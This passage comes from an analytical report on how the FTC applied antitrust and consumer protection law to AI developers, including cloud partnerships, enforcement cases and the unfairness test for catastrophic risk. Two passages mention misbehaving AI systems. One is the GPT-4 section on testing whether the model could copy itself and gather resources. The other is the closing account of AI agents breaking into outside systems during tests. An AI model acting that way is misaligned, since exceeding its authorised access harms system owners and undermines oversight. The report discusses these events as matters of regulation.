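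An enforcer also has a tactical reason to sound confident, because a company she sues can cite any gap she admits. So Khan may have had more doubts than she expressed in public. The gaps she did mention concerned money and market power, and she did not claim in any of these texts that existing law could prevent a catastrophe.

### Why existing law covers a new technology

Congress wrote the main competition statutes in general terms. The Sherman Act of 1890 does not limit its ban on restraints of trade to any product or industry. When Congress drafted the FTC Act in 1914, it chose not to list every unfair method of competition, because businesses would keep inventing new ones. These statutes therefore already apply to a company that uses software to fix prices.

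When Congress wants an exception, it writes one into law. The FTC Act excludes banks and airlines, among others, and separate statutes protect some joint activity by farmers and insurers. In September 2023, Representative Deborah Ross introduced a bill that, according to Mintz, would have let independent musicians jointly bargain with AI developers and jointly refuse to license their music. Without such a law, competing musicians who refuse together risk violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if their cause is sympathetic.

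Courts read these exceptions narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979). A Texas insurer had agreed with pharmacies that its customers would pay $2 for each prescription and the insurer would reimburse the pharmacy for the cost of the drug. Pharmacies outside the scheme sued, alleging price fixing. The insurer relied on a statute that exempts the "business of insurance". The Court held, by five votes to four, that the exemption did not apply merely because one party was an insurance company. Insurance means spreading risk among policyholders, and in these agreements the insurer was simply buying drugs cheaply.

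By the same reasoning, if Congress exempted "AI safety research", a court would probably not read those words to cover an agreement on release dates. Frontier labs that wanted protection for a pacing agreement would need a statute that clearly described one. However, courts occasionally infer an exemption when Congress has set up a regulator whose rules plainly conflict with antitrust law, as the Supreme Court did in 2007 for the sale of newly issued shares.

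The lack of an exemption does not make an agreement illegal. In *Royal Drug* the justices decided only that the antitrust laws applied and left open whether the insurer had violated them. AI companies can likewise infer from Khan's phrase that a court can judge their agreements, but not how it would rule. The phrase is also not an argument against asking Congress for an exemption, although her speeches on concentrated power suggest that it would have been hard to persuade her to support one.

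Section 5's test for unfair practices and the rule of reason both take some benefits into account, so real innovation can help a company show that it broke no law. Khan's warning about innovation is still correct because it concerns "lawbreaking", and any benefits that the law recognises are considered before a violation is established.

### The critics, and the replies

Even the Republican senator Ted Cruz, a hostile critic, accepted in *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth* that many existing laws cover how people use AI, including those on credit reporting and civil rights. But he thought Khan stretched the law too far. In a letter to her about the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, which Vote Smart reproduces, he argued that Congress had not authorised the agency to pursue harms such as disinformation.

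*Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* (2023), a response to the Times article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complains more broadly that Khan's call for enforcers to be vigilant does not tell developers what is forbidden. The writer asked whether anyone has violated the FTC Act if an AI system costs someone their job. An agency that acts without saying which harms count could deter useful products along with harmful ones. One can add that a general law enforced after the fact may miss a new danger because nobody had that danger in mind when writing the law.

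Slaughter had told a House hearing in April 2023 that the FTC's duty was, as always, to apply its tools to changing technologies, acquire the expertise to do so well, and not be scared off by talk of a revolution. Khan warned against waiting. According to Mintz, she said that officials in the early 2000s had assumed fast-moving digital markets would correct themselves and had decided to stay out of the way. At the Tech Summit, she said that the agency was also writing "bright-line rules" into its orders, including bans on using some kinds of data and requirements to delete models trained on unlawfully acquired data.

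Those orders reduce the guesswork for companies that handle personal data, but each order legally binds only the company that received it. Other developers must work out whether their own case is similar. Khan's point about delay explains why she wanted to act early, but not what the law forbids. The FTC has a better answer than hers on new dangers, because the ban on unfair practices covers conduct that is "likely to cause" substantial injury. The agency therefore need not always wait for victims, but it would have to show that the injury was likely, which is hard when nothing similar has happened before.

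### The claim since 2025

The FTC's leaders since January 2025 have maintained that existing law applies to AI, at least for fraud and deception. Holyoak's promise to keep policing both assumes that the FTC Act covers AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the FTC's chair to explain how the Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to AI models, and when it overrides state laws that require those models to alter truthful answers. The administration thus used the Act's coverage of AI as a reason to limit new state regulation.

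The FTC's attitude to innovation has changed more. Khan treated claims of innovation as a possible cover for breaking the law, while Holyoak and Ferguson have seen AI's progress mainly as a reason for regulators to hold back.

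## The staff documents on competition in generative AI

In a New York Times article in May 2023, Khan named cloud services, computing power and data as areas where a few companies could gain control of AI. On 29 June, staff of the FTC's Bureau of Competition and Office of Technology explained how that might happen in a post titled *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*. They described what a company needs to build a generative AI model, who already had those things, and how the owners could keep others out. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law over AI.

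### Data, skilled staff and computing power

Developers usually build a model in stages. In *pre-training*, they train the model on an enormous amount of data until it has a broad command of language, images or some other domain. In *fine-tuning*, they adjust it for a particular use, such as answering questions. The staff thought newcomers would struggle mainly with pre-training.

Established companies may have spent years collecting data from their own users, especially if they run large online platforms. They are also more likely than newcomers to have good tools for gathering data from elsewhere. The staff expected newcomers to have particular trouble in fields such as healthcare and finance, where much of the data is not widely available. The staff also said that having large amounts of data is not unlawful in itself.

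Few people know how to build these models, and the staff worried that powerful companies would try to stop their engineers from leaving. They could do this with non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after quitting. The FTC had proposed in January 2023 to ban most of these clauses, and it adopted the ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect. The clauses probably matter less in AI than in many industries, because California, where several leading labs are based, generally refuses to enforce them.

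Pre-training also takes large numbers of specialised chips, which newcomers usually rent from a few cloud providers. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and a technique known as LoRA lets a developer do it on consumer-grade chips. But the developer still needs a base model, and must build one, work with a company that has one, or use a publicly available one. The staff concluded that the cost of pre-training could leave a few incumbents in control of the best base models. They also noted that some markets for specialised chips were, or could become, highly concentrated, and that cloud providers were already rationing chips.

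The staff saw open-source models as a possible source of competition. In 2022, after companies made major advances with closed image generators, open-source developers produced models that soon overtook the closed ones. Almost anyone could then adapt an image generator on fairly cheap hardware. The staff thought open models might also make other AI markets more competitive, if they could match closed models in quality. But they warned of "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a company attracts customers and data with an open product, then closes it once customers depend on it.

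The staff also expected *network effects*, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. A developer can use its users' conversations to improve its model, which brings in more users, so the first company to become popular may be hard to catch. Customers who build their business on one cloud may also find it hard to leave, for example because the provider charges high fees for moving data out.

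Critics have mostly attacked the points about data and network effects. ICLE (2024), a research centre generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, told Japan's competition authority that concerns about data protecting AI incumbents may be unwarranted, and it doubted that the big platforms of the 2000s would come to dominate generative AI. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that existing remedies for exclusive dealing and monopolisation can deal with any abuses. On remedies, it is closer to the FTC staff's position than it may seem, since the staff proposed no new rules on data and planned to enforce existing laws. Brattle's *Generative AI Drawing the US Battle Lines* (2024) took a middle position, that it was too early to tell whether any part of the industry would consolidate in this way.

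### How a cloud provider could shut out competitors

The staff named several tactics. A company could *bundle* a new chatbot with software that businesses already buy, or *tie* the two by refusing to sell one without the other. It could make exclusive deals or steer its users towards its own AI products. A cloud provider with its own models could favour itself and its partners over newcomers. A company that lets other businesses connect their software to its model through an application programming interface (API) could write the terms to protect its own products. Large companies could also buy promising competitors, or buy an important application and then cut off the competitors that relied on it.

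Suppose a start-up needs 5,000 chips for three months to train a model, and during a shortage only one cloud provider can supply them. The provider, which sells its own chatbot, will rent out the chips only if the start-up also agrees to host its finished product there for five years at $40 million a year. Another provider would charge $32 million a year for the same hosting. The condition therefore costs the start-up an extra $40 million over five years, but the start-up will sign if training the model is worth more to it than that.

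The second provider loses a customer despite offering a better price. If most AI start-ups have to accept the same terms, the second provider may never earn enough from them to buy its own chips and end the shortage that gives the first provider its power. The first provider also gets a steady income from a competitor's chatbot and can see how much computing power the chatbot uses.

This arrangement is a tie, because the start-up cannot rent the chips without buying the hosting. Whether it is illegal depends largely on whether the provider has power over the supply of chips and how much of the hosting business its contracts close off to competitors. Courts treat exclusive contracts similarly. Perkins Coie, a law firm that wrote a guide to the post, said that exclusive deals often stimulate competition but can cause concern when they give one company control of a critical input. The firm cited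 *McWane v. FTC*, in which the court upheld the FTC's finding against a leading American maker of iron pipe fittings that had threatened to cut off distributors who bought from a new competitor.

The cloud provider in the example could reply that it needs long commitments from customers because it pays for data centres long before it earns anything from them. This defence is plausible, but weaker if the provider could easily rent the same chips to someone else.

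### The staff posts of 2024

The next year's posts dealt more with consumers. In January 2024, staff wrote about companies that sell access to their models, such as to online retailers that want a customer-service chatbot. Such a company has an incentive to train its models on the data its customers send it. According to Hunton's *FTC Reminds AI Companies to Uphold Privacy Commitments*, the staff told these companies to keep their privacy promises, including those in advertising. Inside Global Tech's *FTC on Models as a Service* (2024) adds that companies could face enforcement for leaving out important facts or using data in ways that harm competition.

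In February, staff warned AI companies against quietly rewriting their terms of service to use more of their customers' data. They wrote that a business that collected data under one set of promises could not "unilaterally renege on those commitments". Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) reports that one of their precedents was a case against 1Health, a genetic testing company. The FTC had accused it of expanding the range of third parties with which it could share personal data without notifying its customers. A March post on algorithmic pricing said that competitors' use of software to fix prices is still price fixing.

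The FTC's published text of Khan's January 2024 Tech Summit remarks cites staff posts in the footnotes to her warnings about deceived users, interoperability and changed terms of service. This suggests that the staff were expressing the chair's views.

A July 2024 post discussed open-weight models, whose *weights*, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, anyone can download. Jung, in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, quoted it as connecting the risks of such models with "lowered costs and barriers". *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*, a July speech to start-up founders, lists lower costs and barriers among the benefits. The two are consistent, because open weights make a model cheaper to adapt for start-ups and criminals alike. TechFreedom (2024), the technology policy group where Jung worked, wanted the FTC to address the risks through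 Section 5's ban on unfair practices and opposed a California bill that it said would create an agency to license open-weight models.

The July post is no longer on the FTC's website. According to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, which cites a Wired report, in 2025 the agency removed it and at least two other AI posts by Khan's staff. Common Dreams says the agency gave no explanation.

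### The study of the AI partnerships

On 25 January 2024, the day of the Tech Summit, the FTC announced a 6(b) study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The Commission, then made up of three Democrats, had voted to order all five companies (Alphabet, in Google's case) to answer questions and hand over documents. The companies supplied information until September. Staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on 17 January 2025, three days before Khan's chairmanship ended.

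The main financial figures in the report came from news articles and company announcements:

| Partnership | Cloud provider's investment | Developer's promised spending on that provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

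The investments add up to $24.3 billion, and much of that money was due to return to the investors, an arrangement staff called "circular spending". Anthropic, for example, promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested. At least one of the companies had said publicly that it decided on investments and cloud contracts separately, but internal documents suggested that several saw them as linked. One cloud provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

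A provider also wrote that it would recover its infrastructure spending even if its AI partner defaulted, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. At least while computing power is scarce, this undercuts the defence in the example above that a provider needs long commitments to cover its costs.

The partnerships gave the cloud providers several kinds of influence. The providers received equity and a share of some revenue, although Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic were reportedly non-voting. At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

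Some terms restricted the developers' dealings with others. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. At least one developer effectively could not release a new model to its own customers before offering it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a much better version for them.

The staff paid particular attention to the information that passed between partners, because all three cloud providers also develop their own AI models. At least one planned to train its models on the outputs of its partner's models. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until it had a competitive model of its own. Another respondent called the engineers whom the partners placed in each other's teams "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. A provider could also see its partner's weekly revenue, which companies do not normally show to a competitor.

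The staff worried that these terms would make it hard for developers to leave. Moving is slow even when no contract hinders it. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud and, judging by changes to its public code, was still moving them 17 months later.

Other developers could also suffer. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed "bursts" of chips but "can't commit to long term deals". This is the closest the documents come to the example of the tied chips. But the provider may have been short of chips and preferred its larger customers, rather than using the shortage to force start-ups into other purchases.

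The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they said that a proper analysis of the effects on competition would require evidence from companies outside the study. Khan was more definite in the FTC press release, where she said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* called the report a "nothing-burger" without any disturbing findings. The staff found no violations, but they had not looked for any. The report is valuable mostly for the contract terms it discloses, which outsiders had known only in part. Its main weakness for outside readers is that the public version conceals which company wrote or agreed to many of the things it describes.

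The Commission voted to release the report. Ferguson and Holyoak each issued a statement that partly concurred and partly dissented, and according to the FTC each joined the other's. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) began with AI's "remarkable promise" for innovation, growth and workers' productivity. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' commentary, *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, found support in both statements for tougher enforcement against the largest technology companies. The firm expected the new leadership to follow up on what the staff had written about those companies. Suspicion of them therefore extended beyond Khan's side of the Commission.

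### Catastrophe and safety in the staff documents

Neither the June 2023 post nor the report on the partnerships mentions catastrophe, extinction, loss of control over AI systems, or weapons. The June post describes only one misuse, in which people removed the restrictions on open-source image generators and made intimate images of others without their consent.

The word "safety" appears once in the main text of the partnerships report, in a statement OpenAI made in July 2024. Microsoft was giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI said it would host regular stakeholder meetings, partly to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". The staff also wrote that developers want to reduce "harm and errors" and make models better "aligned" with human preferences. They were explaining how fine-tuning makes a chatbot's answers more useful, not discussing whether people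 could control a much more capable system.

The FTC did not ask about safety testing in its orders. One request covered each company's influence over its partner's decisions to launch or discontinue products, so some of the answers may have touched on safety, but the staff published no such answers. The posts on privacy promises, changed terms and pricing covered narrower subjects, to which extinction was not relevant.

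The silence probably reflects how the government divided its work. The NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models in July 2024, the same month as the FTC staff's post. That report, which President Biden had requested in an executive order on AI, covered biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks as well as competition. FTC staff had no such instructions, and their expertise was in markets and consumer protection. Still, eleven weeks after Khan gave her 15% estimate, the Commission sent its orders to several of the companies most likely to build the systems she had been asked about, and the estimate had no visible effect on the questions.

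Some of the findings matter for safety, though the staff discussed them only as matters of competition. The report quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". If he was right, OpenAI could not have ended work on a dangerous model simply by stopping its own work. The requirement to keep a partner's cloud up to date could also prevent a developer from trying out a new model on a small group of its own customers before giving it to the partner's customers.

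### The staff's predictions and the market in 2026

The staff mostly wrote about what could happen, which makes their predictions hard to refute. Their concern about the cost of computing power has held up best. In April 2024 Amodei said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few companies can spend that much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest models in 2026, were all subjects of the study that the FTC began in January 2024.

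The staff warned that large companies would buy up competitors, and something similar happened in 2024. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each hired the leaders of an AI start-up (Inflection, Character.AI and Adept respectively) and licensed its technology without buying the company. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. These deals moved scarce engineers to the largest companies, as the staff had feared, although non-compete clauses played little part.

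The exclusive contracts did not last as long as the staff had feared. Four days after the staff published their report, Microsoft announced that OpenAI could use other providers for new computing capacity if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right of first refusal in October 2025, and within a week OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic, which already used Amazon's and Google's clouds, agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

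OpenAI and Anthropic, which every cloud provider wants as customers, could therefore loosen their ties. Smaller start-ups have much less to bargain with, so they may not be able to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic also still depended on the large clouds. In the October agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft.

The evidence for strong network effects is weaker. Anthropic and Google have at times overtaken OpenAI since it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic did so without a large consumer platform to supply it with data. If users' data improved models fast enough to protect the first mover, OpenAI should have pulled steadily further ahead. ICLE was right to doubt that data alone would protect the early leaders, at least from competitors that could raise billions of dollars.

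Developers have had capable open-weight models since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, but the best closed models are still ahead in 2026. Open models have therefore not repeated what happened with image generators. The NTIA had predicted that open weights were "unlikely to substantially impact" the most advanced part of the industry, because developers would still need computing power and other resources.

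Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August urging the United States to build an open ecosystem, in which people can download, change and run models on their own infrastructure. The letter is advocacy, and Microsoft has a commercial interest because many businesses that download a free model will still rent the computers to run it, often from Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

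## What the investigations and cases covered, and whether the law reaches catastrophic risk

### The demand to OpenAI

Six months before the FTC sent its questions about the AI partnerships, it asked OpenAI about safety testing in a consumer protection investigation that became public through a leak. On 13 July 2023 The Washington Post published a copy of the agency's *civil investigative demand* to the company. Such a demand works much like a subpoena. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called the leak of such a confidential document extraordinary in its commentary, *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*.

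The demand was 20 pages long (Fortune, 2023). According to Mintz (2023), its stated subject was whether OpenAI had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" or in unfair or deceptive practices relating to "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". Most of the questions fitted that description. The FTC asked where OpenAI had got its training data, how it advertised its products, and what complaints it had received about false or harmful statements about people. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds Are Investigating ChatGPT’s Hallucination Problem*, one radio host was already suing for libel because ChatGPT had allegedly placed him in an embezzlement case he had nothing to do with. The FTC also asked about a bug in March 2023 that had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details.

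Gizmodo reports that the agency also asked how OpenAI assessed safety and risk before releasing a product, and asked for examples of models the company had withheld over safety concerns. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency also requested complaints about specific instances of a model causing any of the harms that OpenAI had listed as "safety challenges" in a report on its GPT-4 model.

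That list, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, begins with hallucinations and includes the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons and the "potential for risky emergent behaviors". OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that the model probably could not yet do so.

The Khan FTC asked OpenAI about weapons and about something close to loss of control, but its lawyers borrowed the list of topics from OpenAI and asked only for complaints about harm a model had already caused. OpenAI is unlikely to have had many complaints about weapons in July 2023. The question about withheld models is more interesting, because an honest answer would have shown what OpenAI considered too dangerous to sell. ArentFox Schiff thought the agency was partly educating itself and partly looking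 for contradictions between OpenAI's records and its public claims.

The FTC brought no case against OpenAI while Khan was chair. Senator Cruz objected to the demand in his September 2023 letter to Khan (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). He wrote that the FTC had traditionally acted on harm from a product's use and left its design alone, and he compared Khan's approach to regulating how phones are built in order to enforce the do-not-call list. He also asked who had signed the demand and whether the commissioners had voted on it.

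Two months later the commissioners made such demands easier to issue by approving one resolution for AI investigations in general. According to National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update*, the agency announced the resolution on 21 November 2023, and it covers any product that uses AI, claims to use it, or claims to detect it. The FTC said that all three commissioners voted for the resolution and that it lasts ten years, so Khan's successors inherited it. The announcement named fraud, deception, invasions of privacy and control of essential inputs by a few companies. It did not mention physical danger, although the phrase "other unfair practices" could cover it.

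### The cases

The best-known AI cases that the Commission brought while Khan was chair were these:

| Announced | Company | Harm alleged | Main result | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Amazon (Alexa) | Kept children's voice recordings and undermined parents' requests to delete them | $25 million penalty; limits on using the data to improve products | 3–0 |
| May 2023 | Ring, owned by Amazon | Let staff watch customers' private videos; failed to stop hackers taking over cameras | $5.8 million; deletion of models built on videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully | 3–0 |
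| December 2023 | Rite Aid | Used facial recognition that wrongly marked shoppers as thieves | Five-year ban on the technology; deletion of images and models | 3–0 |
| September 2024 | DoNotPay | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it matched a human one | $193,000 and a ban on unsupported claims | 5–0 |
| September 2024 | Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine | Promised false profits from online shops supposedly run with AI | Courts halted the schemes while the cases continued | 5–0 in each |
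| September 2024 | Rytr | Sold a tool that could write fake reviews | Ban on selling a review-writing service | 3–2 |

The FTC announced the September 2024 cases on one day as "Operation AI Comply". Most of them involved an old kind of fraud with AI as a selling point. The Amazon and Ring cases were about how companies handled recordings. None of these complaints alleged a catastrophe or the risk of one. The well-known case that came closest to involving a danger to life was a November 2024 complaint against Evolv, which sold AI scanners to schools. The FTC said that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners found weapons, and cited a student who was stabbed with a knife that a scanner had missed.

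In January 2025 the three Democrats also referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. They did not publish the complaint, and Ferguson objected to the referral.

The Rite Aid case is the most relevant to concerns about dangerous models. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain had put a facial recognition system into hundreds of stores without checking its accuracy. It said employees acting on false matches had followed customers, accused them of theft and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl. The agency called this an unfair practice, even though Rite Aid had not lied to shoppers about the system. On the same theory, a company would act unfairly if it deployed a risky frontier model without reasonable testing. But Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the theory, and the case concerned harm that misidentified shoppers had already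 suffered.

### The Rytr dissents and the order the FTC withdrew

The Rytr case concerned when the maker of an AI tool is responsible for what customers might do with it. Rytr's software could turn a few words into a detailed product review with specifics the user had never supplied. The FTC said some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The three Democratic commissioners considered the service unfair and also charged Rytr with giving others the means to deceive, a theory lawyers call "means and instrumentalities". The law firm ArentFox Schiff had predicted in 2023 that the FTC might extend this theory to an AI tool that made data breaches easy.

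Ferguson and Holyoak both dissented, and each joined the other's statement. Holyoak argued that the complaint failed the test for unfairness because it identified no false review that anyone had posted and it gave no weight to the tool's usefulness for honest customers. Ferguson argued that a supplier is liable if its product is inherently deceptive or if it knows a customer will use the product to deceive. He said Rytr's tool had lawful uses and that condemning it for the possibility of fraud "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers".

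Their view later prevailed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review orders from the previous administration that might burden AI innovation. That December the agency, with Ferguson as chair, reopened the Rytr order and set it aside, saying the complaint had never met the legal requirements. By the end of 2025 it had not set aside the Amazon, Ring, Rite Aid or DoNotPay orders, and it had finalised the DoNotPay order after Ferguson took over. The Republicans thus kept the cases about false claims and careless handling of data, but rejected the one that held a developer responsible for possible misuse of a general tool. Suing a lab over a model that might help a terrorist would require something like the theory they rejected.

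### The unfairness test applied to a dangerous model

Congress wrote the present test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The Commission's unanimous 2016 decision in the case of LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor computer security, is the fullest guide to how the agency reads these words. Edith Ramirez, then the chair, wrote the decision.

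Suppose a lab releases a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million Americans. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, or $10 billion at $10 million a life. Three more months of testing and repairs would halve the risk, but the lab skips them to beat a competitor.

Death is plainly a substantial injury. The lab would probably argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the death. Ramirez, in *Opinion of the Commission*, quotes a federal appeals court's ruling against the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak security had let hackers steal guests' data. The court held that a company could be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly. A lab that had published a warning about weapons would have trouble calling such misuse unforeseeable. Ferguson's argument in Rytr would favor the lab, since the model would also have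 millions of honest users.

The requirement that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury is the easiest to satisfy, because people cannot avoid a pandemic by giving up a lab's product. Most of the victims would never have bought anything from the lab, but that need not matter. LabMD's patients had not chosen the company either; their doctors had sent samples to it.

Weighing the benefits takes more work. In Wyndham, the court compared the harm from weak security with the cost of making it stronger. The comparison here is between the deaths that extra testing would prevent and the cost of the delay. Halving the risk saves an expected 500 lives, worth $5 billion. If users lose $1 billion by waiting three months, skipping the tests is unfair. If they lose $8 billion, it is lawful. For extinction, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all 340 million Americans means 340,000 expected deaths,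 equivalent to $3.4 trillion, and hardly any product could justify adding that risk to save a little time.

The statute therefore suits the problem surprisingly well, up to the word "likely". One chance in a thousand is not likely in ordinary English.

### LabMD and the meaning of "likely"

LabMD tested samples for doctors and held personal data on more than 750,000 patients. A billing manager there used LimeWire, a file-sharing program, to listen to music, and the program also made available a 1,718-page file containing the names, Social Security numbers and medical test codes of about 9,300 people. For 11 months, anyone on the network could have downloaded the file. But the FTC's lawyers could not show that anyone had misused it, or that anyone had found it there except a security company trying to sell its services to LabMD.

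An administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the case in 2015. He took "likely" to mean highly probable, and found that the lawyers had proved at best that harm was possible. The Commission overruled him. It decided that the probability of an injury must be considered together with its size, so a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if its probability is low. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, summarises the resulting standard as whether a practice poses a "significant risk" of injury.

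Ramirez supported this with two older cases. In 1973 the Commission condemned a company for handing out free razor blades in a way that could put them in children's hands, although no child had yet been hurt. In 1984 it found that International Harvester had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers that fuel could spurt from a tractor's hot tank when they opened the cap. The company had sold more than a million of the machines, and over several decades the fuel had burned about a dozen people, one of them fatally. WilmerHale notes that the Commission called this "the quintessential unfairness case".

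These precedents fit a dangerous AI model less well than they first appear to. Any one tractor was very unlikely to cause an accident, but with more than a million in use some injuries were almost certain, and farmers had already suffered them. Much the same is true of razor blades mailed to thousands of homes. By contrast, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is a single risk imposed on everyone at once. In the other 999 cases nothing happens, and a court looking back would see no victims.

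LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the company's home state of Georgia. In November 2016 the court suspended the Commission's order until it could decide the appeal, saying it did not think "likely" could reasonably include "something that has a low likelihood". The ruling was preliminary and unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it is the clearest judicial reaction to the Commission's theory.

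The final judgment, in June 2018, avoided the issue. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, and struck down the order because it was too vague to enforce. The Commission had told LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect data, without saying what the company must do or stop doing. The court reasoned that a judge could not tell whether a company had complied with such an order, even though the company could be penalised for violating it.

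There are good reasons to want the Commission's reading, because if "likely" means "more likely than not", the agency cannot act against a product with a 40% chance of killing thousands until the deaths have occurred. But the Commission's reading sets no obvious lower limit on probability, so an official who imagines a big enough disaster can condemn almost anything. The phrase "significant risk" is meant to prevent that, but it does not specify a probability. Judges are also freer to reject an agency's reading than they were before June 2024, when they generally had to accept a reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*, they now decide the meaning for themselves.

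Even Khan's 15% estimate would be hard to use in court. The probability is not high, and it covered AI as a whole, whereas the FTC has to sue a particular company over a particular practice. If a hundred model releases shared that risk equally and independently, each would carry about 0.16%. The agency would then need evidence for the share it attributed to the release in question. In LabMD, its lawyers could call an expert who ran surveys on identity theft, a crime with many victims. No comparable data exist for an AI takeover. Ramirez wrote that the agency need not quantify a risk precisely, but it does have to persuade a judge that the risk exists.

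A charge of deception would be easier to prove. If a lab promises customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can sue over the broken promise without proving that a disaster was possible. But a lab that openly admits its product might kill people has deceived nobody, so this kind of enforcement can encourage companies to promise less.

### Timing and remedies

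In the LabMD case, more than ten years passed between the discovery of the file and the final judgment. The FTC issued its complaint in August 2013, and the company stopped testing samples five months later, long before the Commission ruled that LabMD had broken the law. AI companies have released several generations of models in less time.

The agency can act faster by asking a federal court for an injunction when it believes that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so in principle it could try to stop a release. But it would have to know about the danger first, and the FTC Act does not require companies to notify it before they train or release a model. The agency could also require certain tests by making a general rule in advance, but Congress allows such rules only against unfair practices that are prevalent, and writing one takes years. Khan's rule on cancelling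 subscriptions was not finished until October 2024, and an appeals court threw it out the next summer because the agency had missed a procedural step.

The FTC's remedies are also weaker than people often assume. Mintz and a Washington Post report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, both mentioned fines as a possible outcome of the OpenAI investigation. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company has also broken a rule or an earlier order. Amazon paid a penalty over Alexa because the FTC had also accused it of breaking a rule on children's privacy. Liability of any size may also not deter a company from risking an outcome that would leave nobody to sue.

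An order to delete a model, as in the Ring and Rite Aid settlements, removes the source of the danger only if the company has the sole copy. It doesn't work if anyone can download the model's weights or if thieves have already taken them. Under the 2018 judgment, an order telling a lab to develop AI "reasonably safely" would probably be too vague to enforce. The FTC would have to specify the tests and the results that should stop a release, and it has little expertise in either.

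Still, an order of this kind restrains a lab without any agreement among competitors. But the FTC would have to sue the other labs separately, or they would take the restrained lab's customers.

### The 2026 inquiry into AI labs

In 2026 the FTC applied the same consumer protection powers to AI safety more directly than it had under Khan. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during tests, the agency opened an inquiry, which it confirmed on 30 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that on 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy policies. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives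 on 26 October, and Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry could lead to changes in how it designs its models.

Ferguson, who had dissented in Rytr, was now leading an investigation into AI developers. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers might have misused its tool, whereas the developers under investigation ran the agents themselves. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that he suggested developers should be liable when they instruct an agent in a cybersecurity test and the test results in a hack.

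By early November the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law. Khan, long out of office, had claimed that shipping defective agents can be an unfair practice. The agency could make that case without relying on LabMD. The break-ins have already happened, so it could allege that the companies' conduct "causes" injury, and no judge would need to decide how small a chance of injury can be "likely".

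## How the agency treated agreements between competitors

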